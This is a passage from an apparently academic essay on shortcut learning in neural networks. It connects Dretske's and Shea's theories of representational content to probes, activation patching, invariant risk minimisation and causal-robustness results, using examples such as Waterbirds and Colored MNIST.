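*Use and usability* separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a state carries information about something, whether that information is in a usable format, and whether the rest of the system actually uses it. The paper also discusses whether the information is useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls usually isn't useful to a rat looking for food, but it would be if the rat could climb out.

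The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them a great deal before it can easily identify the object. The pixels in a picture of a bird likewise carry all the information about the bird that any later state of the network could have. Carrying information is therefore a weak requirement, so researchers often test whether a linear classifier can extract the information, assuming that the next layer or brain area could do the same. This tests whether the information is in a usable format, but information can pass the test and still have no effect on what the system does.

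In the Waterbirds network, the last activations carried usable information about the bird before the retraining. The original last layer used some of it but gave too much weight to the background. Dretske's definition concerns only whether a state carries information, so a network that answers from the background may still carry nomic information about birds, since a bird's species determines the shape and plumage that the earlier states respond to.

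### How a probe can take a shortcut itself

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. The new last layer in Kirichenko's experiment is a probe for the kind of bird. A probe learns from examples too, so it can pick up the same shortcuts as the network.

Suppose the activations contain one signal for the bird, which is right 90% of the time, and one for the background, which matches the bird 95% of the time in the original data. If the errors are independent, the best way to combine the signals is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

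bird: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.2

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9

When the bird and the background conflict, the background determines the probe's output. A probe trained on these data would be right 95% of the time by using the background, and a careless researcher might mistakenly conclude that it had found a representation of waterbirds. In balanced data, the background is right half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 and the probe has to use the bird.

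Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found this effect in real networks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining the last layer on new pictures sharply raised accuracy in the worst group when those pictures had a better balance of groups than the training data, but was no better than ordinary training when the balance was the same. Earlier work had suggested that retraining helped even with the same imbalance, but these apparent exceptions came from methods that had indirectly improved the balance. The experiments didn't support the researchers' initial hypothesis that retraining helped because the network's activations for training pictures had collapsed into tight clusters, one for each label, and unseen pictures gave the new layer a better start.

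When there are more activations than training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new examples. Those examples must include cases where the cue and the target disagree, as in a test of the network itself.

### Changing the activations to test use

Even a perfect probe can't show that the network uses what the probe reads, because the probe isn't part of the network. To test use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a common method called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. It gives part of the network the values it would have had for a different input. For Waterbirds, the procedure could be:

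1. Run the network on a gull in front of a forest.
2. Run it on a sparrow in front of the same forest, and save the activations that seem to register the bird.
3. Run it on the gull again, but replace those activations with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the answer moves towards "landbird".

If copying the saved activations changes the network's output, the network uses those activations to choose between the labels. Activations saved from the same gull in front of a lake would similarly test the background. The network really produces the copied values, but they may form an unusual combination with the values left in place. A backup route through the network can also hide the effect, just as removing one of two sufficient cues from a picture can leave the label unchanged.

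The researcher must also change the right set of units. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues use as an example, two units respond to the numbers x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are 0 exactly when the numbers are equal. But h₁ is also 0 whenever x₁ is smaller, so only the two units together carry the information that the numbers are equal. To test whether the network uses that information, we have to replace both values together.

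Changing the input can reveal something about which information a system uses, without intervening on its activations. *Use and usability* gives the example of frogs that snap at cardboard cutouts with the shape and movement of worms, which suggests that the frogs rely only on what the cutouts and worms have in common. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does a similar test with Waterbirds, replacing the background with one of the opposite kind and leaving the bird's size, position and edges unchanged. Such tests show which cue affects the answer, but not which internal state is responsible.

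An intervention can show that a state affects a network's output, but not what the state represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of the network and for the input property it supposedly represents. Finding the part doesn't settle whether it represents cats or merely cat-shaped things. Settling that requires a theory of content, and on several such theories, what a state represents depends on how it acquired its function.

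### What training selects

Training changes the weights to lower the average error on the training examples. It rewards a state for carrying information about the target only if that information lowers the error.

Once Sagawa's network classified every training picture correctly, a better rule for the 56 waterbirds on land could do little to improve its training results. The network could have memorised those pictures individually. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty for large weights, which makes individual pictures harder to memorise, the network still got 97.6% of the training pictures right on average. But its accuracy in the worst training group fell to 35.7%, which hardly affected the average because the group was so small.

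The most predictive cue doesn't always win either. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. To vary the two separately, they invented data with two hidden features, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each input was a list of 100 numbers,

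x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the α's set how strongly each feature appears. The core feature was always right 90% of the time. The researchers made the shortcut equally or less predictive but amplified it by raising α_s.

They then tested each network on 900 inputs that evenly covered the possible combinations of the two features. The shortcut bias is how much more the network's answers followed the shortcut than the best possible classifier's answers would.

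When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when it was 64 times as strong as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased. Networks that could only add and multiply by constants showed little bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

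A mathematical analysis of a simplified network with one such layer points the same way. Let μ be the distance of a feature's average from zero in each class, measured in standard deviations, so that a larger μ means a more predictive feature. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the less predictive feature if that feature is more than 1.28 / 1.04 ≈ 1.23 times as strong. The threshold is only rough, because it comes from several approximations, including an assumption that the features vary little within each class. But it shows how a feature's strength can compensate for its lower reliability.

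A ResNet-18 trained on pictures also favoured a large circle over a small square when the colour of each shape indicated the label. It did so even when the square was more predictive. In pictures where the bird was 99% predictive of the label, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy far more than it would for an optimal classifier when bird and background conflicted. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped the network use the bird.

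Training can favour a cue because it covers many pixels, which is unrelated to whether the cue depends lawfully on the target. A network's preference for one cue over another also does not show that the preferred cue carried more information.

### When training recruits a state by accident

This is a problem for Dretske's proposal in *Explaining Behavior* that a state gets its content from what explains its role. Shea describes an animal whose internal state correlates with whether a peanut is on the left or the right. Because of that correlation, the animal is rewarded when it reaches left or right in response to the state, and learning connects the state to the movement. Dretske calls the correlation a structuring cause of the behaviour, because it explains why the state now controls the animal's reaching. On his proposal, the state therefore represents where the peanut is.

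Shea generalises this by saying that a correlation gives a state its content if it directly explains how the system came to produce its useful results and how it produces them reliably in varied conditions. A frog's eye cells respond to little black things, but that helps the frog only because little black things are usually food. The cells' correlation with flying food explains the frog's success directly, so it fixes their content. Shea says the correlation can also develop while the system is learning, as it does in an artificial network, but it must hold for a single reason and not by accident.

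A hypothetical case shows why a fixed dataset makes this awkward. One picture library has a policy of printing its tag on all its horse photographs. Another tosses a coin for each photograph to decide whether to print the tag, and by a very unlikely chance the tag ends up on all the horse photographs and no others. The two sets of files are identical, pixel for pixel. We train the same network on each set, with the same starting weights and the same order of pictures. Every update depends only on the weights, the pictures and the labels, so the two trained networks are identical.

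In both cases, a state that responds to the tag came to control the answer because the tag agreed with the label in the training pictures. If a correlation gives the state its content just by explaining this, an accidental correlation does so as well as a lawful one, and the requirement that the correlation be non-accidental is unnecessary. If the requirement is necessary, the state's content depends on something that made no difference to the training.

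Such flukes hardly ever happen in large, varied datasets. With 100 photographs, the chance that the coin would select exactly the horses is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. But their rarity doesn't answer the objection in principle, and coincidences are a real danger with data from only fifteen speakers.

Shea gives a more principled reply, that behaviour which brings a benefit by accident, with no systematic explanation, doesn't even begin to give the system a function. Training rewarded the use of the accidental tag thousands of times, and a defender of the tag could argue that this looks systematic. But the network saw the same photographs again and again. Repeating them added no new cases in which the tag and the horse went together, so it gave one coincidence many chances to affect the weights.

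One could also appeal to the intentions of the engineers, who wanted a network that detects horses. Shea allows that a designer's intentions can give a system functions. Training directly rewards agreement with the labels and only indirectly rewards detecting horses, so by the reasoning about the frog, the state might represent "labelled as a horse". The engineers' intentions would help with this problem because they favour horses over labels. But Shea sets such functions aside when explaining where content first comes from, because they depend on what the designers already think. These functions also belong to the network's output, and don't show that a particular state inside it carries information about horses.

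The best reply is that the explanation of the weights extends beyond the dataset. In the first library, the policy explains why the tags and horses agreed in the files, and that agreement explains the weights. Nothing explains the agreement in the second library, so the lawful connection helped produce only the first network, even though the two networks are the same.

A cause still explains an effect when it works through something in between. We say that the animal learned to reach left because the peanut was on the left, even though we learn nothing more from the peanut's location once we know which signals reached the animal's brain and which movements brought a reward. In the same way, the library's policy can still explain the training, even though we learn nothing more from the policy once we know what is in the files.

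This reply keeps both parts of Shea's account, but it means that two identical networks can differ in what their states represent. Dretske and Shea can accept that, since both already make content depend on history. But a researcher could not tell the two networks apart by looking inside them, because probes and interventions would give the same results for both. The researcher would have to ask the libraries how they decide which photographs to tag.

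## Training for stable dependence and what success shows

People will check a picture library's tags only if they already suspect them. A more general approach is to collect pictures from several libraries. If the tag goes with horses in one library but not in another, training can use the difference to make a network rely on cues that go with horses in every library.

### One predictor for every environment

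Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that researchers usually discard this evidence. The handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but the people who prepared the dataset shuffled it so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. After that, nobody could check which patterns held for every writer.

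They illustrate the value of separate environments with three quantities:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Let Y be the target, X₁ one of its causes and X₂ one of its effects. Suppose the variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone multiplies X₁ by 1 in both environments. The best from X₂ alone multiplies X₂ by σ² / (σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. With both inputs, the best weights in the first environment are 1/11 for X₁ and 10/11 for X₂, so ordinary training relies mostly on X₂. If something other than Y later determined X₂, those predictions could be wrong by any amount, while a rule based on X₁ would work as before.

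Invariant risk minimisation looks for rules of the second kind. Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an input into a representation, w the final predictor that turns the representation into an answer, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. The method is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

on condition that w is the best possible predictor for Φ in every training environment.

For the usual measures of error, the condition means that a given state of the representation must make the target equally probable in every environment where that state occurs. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

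minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole network and w is a number that multiplies its output. If making the outputs slightly more or less confident would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

In Colored MNIST, a network that uses only colour should assign log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to its preferred label in one training environment and ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 in the other. No single value is best in both, so the network always incurs a penalty. A network that uses only shape should assign log-odds of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 in both environments, so it incurs no penalty.

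| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |

A rule that always followed colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, so the ordinary network relied mostly on colour. Invariant risk minimisation removed most of this reliance without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. Some reliance remained, since the greyscale network scored 6 points higher in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the network was least invariant at its most extreme outputs, and they suspect that too few pictures produced such outputs for the penalty to work well there.

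### A lawful sign can fail the invariance condition

The condition concerns how probable the target is given the state, which can change even when the target produces the state in exactly the same way. Suppose a disease leaves a mark on 90% of patients' X-rays, and 10% of healthy people have a similar mark. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, someone with the mark has a 0.9 probability of being ill. In a clinic where only 10% are ill, the probability is

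(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The biology is the same in both clinics, yet the method would penalise a network for using the mark. If healthy people never had the mark, the probability of disease given the mark would be 1 in both clinics. Dretske's threshold of 1, which seemed too strict for most signs, therefore has the advantage that a signal that meets it does so however common the target is.

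Arjovsky and colleagues link stable prediction to the causes of the target, and they use an imaginary conversation between two students to discuss whether an image is a cause or an effect of its label. One student says that a handwritten digit is an effect of what the writer had in mind. The other replies that people usually make labels by looking at the picture, so the picture causes the label. Both can be right, because the first means the digit the writer intended and the second means the label someone gave the picture. When the target is a biopsy result, the X-ray doesn't cause it, and the best prediction from the X-ray may vary between hospitals.

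### Limits of invariant risk minimisation

The method can detect only those changes that the training environments contain. Splitting one dataset at random gives environments that are all alike, while splitting it by an arbitrary property can create new spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models and sufficiently varied environments, invariance in training carries over to all the environments they consider if there are about

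d − r + d/r

training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent quantities that the representation keeps. With ten inputs and r = 5, this comes to seven environments. With thousands of pixels, it could come to thousands. They couldn't prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, although two environments were enough for Colored MNIST.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski found that invariant risk minimization often fails to recover the best invariant predictor even in a linear model. In a nonlinear model, it can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, even though the method was meant to handle data that don't.

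The penalty also differs from the condition it replaces. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested the penalty on variations of Colored MNIST, and it failed most clearly when colour, not the digit, was the stable cue. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a version of the dataset with two colours for each label and divided the pictures into environments in two ways, one of which changed the ratio of the two colours from 60:40 to 40:60. Invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training either way, while training on greyscale pictures worked perfectly. We should expect this result if the labels had no colour in common, because colour would then have indicated the label equally well in every training environment and passed the test of invariance.

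Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, later published a benchmark of such methods. Delzer and Bender list it among several independent comparisons with mixed results. In some of these comparisons, ordinary training matched or outperformed the methods meant to improve on it.

### Training on generated counterexamples

Researchers can make varied data rather than wait for it. Bender and colleagues used the altered pictures from their image generator both to find misleading cues and to correct the classifier. A "teacher" judges whether the intended feature, such as hair colour, has changed. If it hasn't, they add the altered picture to the training set with its original label. For example, if the generator turns a blond woman into a blond man, the new picture is still labelled "blond". They then retrain the classifier on the larger set, and can repeat the process.

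The teacher can be a person, but in most of the experiments it was another network, trained on data without the misleading correlation. The researchers also tried a teacher that judged at random, and the classifier then did no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more pictures. That control is weaker than it sounds, because a random teacher adds many wrong labels, which would do harm in any case. A better comparison is with pictures that a generator varied without regard to the classifier's mistakes. Those raised accuracy from 51.1% to 54.9% on a simple task with coloured squares, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and made no difference on three of the other four tasks.

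The method works even when the cue and the label always agree in training, because the generator can produce the missing combinations. But the result depends heavily on the generator. With two older generators, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%.

Delzer and Bender compared this method with several others in a reproducibility study. They used datasets of 1,000 pictures in which the cue strongly predicted the label, and a somewhat larger set of ovarian follicle pictures. The table gives average accuracy over the four combinations of label and cue, for six of their nine tests. Group DRO concentrates training on the combination with the most errors. RR-ClArC penalises a network for responding to the direction in its activations that corresponds to the cue.

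| Target and misleading cue | No correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile; opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour; hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
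| Tumour; colour cast skewed in one class only | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Stage of a follicle; its size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Generated counterexamples came first in six of the nine tests and second in two. These results are not fully independent of the earlier paper. Delzer and Bender both worked on it, and the five results for the method that appear in both papers agree to the last decimal, so they probably come from the same runs. The new evidence is four tests in which the cue was skewed in only one class. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 91.5% for squares, from 59.4% to 86.6% for smiles and from 76.2% to 87.2% for hair. For tumours it didn't improve, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because judging an altered picture of tissue takes expert knowledge.

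Last-layer retraining did much worse than it had on Waterbirds, but the conditions were harder. In most tests it used only eight pictures of each combination, all from the original training set. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly before retraining, so retraining had almost no error left to reduce. With the follicles, it used 93 pictures of each combination and came second.

Choosing between versions of a corrected network was also difficult. In the small datasets, the rarest combinations had only two pictures each in the set used for choosing, so accuracy on each could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A version could get both right by luck. For one method and dataset, Delzer and Bender say the choice was basically random.

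All of these corrections require someone to know the intended feature or the misleading one. A successful correction therefore shows that a network can learn to follow the feature people chose, but not that the rejected cue was linked to the label by accident. For example, biologists define a follicle's stage by the layers of cells around the egg, but follicles also get bigger as they develop. Size is an imperfect sign of stage with a biological basis, and the follicle correction trains the network to ignore it.

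### Invariance as lawfulness or as evidence of it

If a network keeps its accuracy across ten hospitals, that is evidence that it doesn't rely on cues whose link to the disease changed between them. It could still rely on a cue whose link stayed the same in all ten, such as chest drains if every hospital took its X-rays after treatment had begun.

How much such a result proves also depends on what a law is. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a relationship is causal if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions, which are changes that set one of its variables from outside. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight is too great, but this relationship is still useful for explaining what springs do. On this view, lawfulness is a matter of degree, and the relationships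 we call laws of nature are invariant under an especially wide range of changes.

Arjovsky and colleagues similarly describe invariance as the main feature of causation. They observe that Newton's law of gravitation is hard to draw as a diagram of causes and effects, but that it clearly stays the same across experimental conditions.

In Woodward's view, a relationship is lawful if it would survive every relevant intervention. But Dretske treats counterfactual support as a symptom of a law, so for him, a relationship's survival through many changes is only evidence that something sustains it.

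This disagreement makes little difference to anyone testing a network. Nobody can carry out every intervention, so on both views, passing a finite number of them is only evidence about the untried cases. The two views also agree about the library that tossed coins to place its tags. Replacing a dog with a horse before the photograph was taken would not have affected the coin, so the correlation between tag and horse fails under intervention even though it held throughout the files.

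Woodward's test is stricter than carrying information requires, though. A network trained to use only relationships that survive intervention could not use the link between the tides and the brightness of the night, even though the moon keeps that link reliable as long as nobody interferes.

### What adapting to every shift would prove

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that success across a large enough set of changes establishes something about causes. They describe the environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. An agent sees some of the variables and makes a decision, such as choosing a label. Its score depends on the decision and the environment. Its *regret*, δ, is how far its expected score falls below the best possible.

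The changes are local interventions, each of which alters a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. It might fix the variable at one value, shift it by a constant or swap yes and no. A mixture applies different interventions with different probabilities. According to the theorem, for almost all such decision problems, we can work out the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the score from the best decisions under every mixture of local interventions. If the agent is slightly worse than the best, we can recover an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ for small δ.

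The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly saying whether a patient is ill and 0 otherwise, and sees nothing about the patient. Let p be the unknown probability of illness when no patient receives a certain treatment. Saying "ill" then beats saying "healthy" by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Now mix in, with probability q, an intervention that makes the patient healthy, which favours "healthy" by 1. The agent should switch answers when

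(1 − q)(2p − 1) = q.

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then 2p − 1 = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, so p = 0.8. We can repeat the procedure with every patient treated. If p is different, we can conclude from the agent's answers alone that the treatment affects the illness.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the score. This is true of most classification but not of steering a robot.
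- No single policy is best whatever the environment is like.
- The set of variables includes every common cause, though the agent needn't observe them all.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on those variables.

The agent may also know which change has occurred. In the two-clinic example, an agent that knew the disease produces the mark and that fewer patients were now ill could lower its estimate from 0.9 to 0.5. An ordinary classifier with fixed weights does not receive this information.

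A finite test suite can't meet the last assumption in the list. A yes-or-no variable allows four local rules, which are keeping its value, swapping it, always setting it to yes and always setting it to no. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, and mixing them in different proportions gives infinitely many more. The proof needs these mixtures because it recovers each probability from the exact proportion at which the agent changes its decision. A suite also usually reports average accuracy, which can hide high regret under one change. Richens and Everitt say that changes in how people select cases are not interventions of this kind, although many shortcuts begin with selection. They expect robustness to a smaller set of changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but not the whole model.

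Even when every assumption is met, the theorem only establishes what someone could work out from the agent's whole pattern of decisions. It doesn't identify an internal state that carries the information, and it leaves open whether a network that fails some of the tests has learned anything about causes.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well has also learned the law governing what it predicts. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data.

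Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet at points along its path. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found one that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

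They call this kind of test an inductive bias probe, because it examines how a network generalises from a little new data. In the board game Othello, for example, the state is the arrangement of pieces, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same arrangement. The researchers gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on some examples and compared its answers for pairs of new inputs:

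respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that always answered 0 would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so both measures are needed. The networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the board itself. Their original task was to predict legal moves, and two different boards can allow the same moves.

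An ordinary probe might give another impression, because it could find many different descriptions of the board in the same activations.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the forces failed to emerge even with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens (the small units into which the orbits are divided). It investigates why, a question the earlier experiments left open.

The result doesn't conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem. The theorem requires low regret under every local intervention, which would include stopping a planet mid-orbit, whereas predicting undisturbed orbits is one task under a limited range of conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover a change of task, such as from predicting positions to predicting forces.

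The result also leaves open the possibility that the network's states depend lawfully on the planets. The thermometer in Dretske's room carries information about the temperature because its liquid expands by a law of physics, even though the thermometer hasn't learned that law. In the same way, a state that predicts where a planet will be next can carry information about the planet's path, even if the network has only rules of thumb. Those rules work because gravity makes the simulated planets move as they do. Kepler's success in predicting orbits from their elliptical shape was likewise no coincidence, even though Newton didn't explain the ellipses until decades later.

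The input contains some of the information that the network failed to use. The force on a planet points towards its sun, so the positions of the two bodies determine the direction of the force. The network lacked a way of generalising that would have made this connection easy to learn from a few examples.

Conversely, a program could have the law without its states carrying any information about the planets. This would happen if it applied Newton's formula perfectly to whatever positions it received, but a broken telescope sent it random ones.
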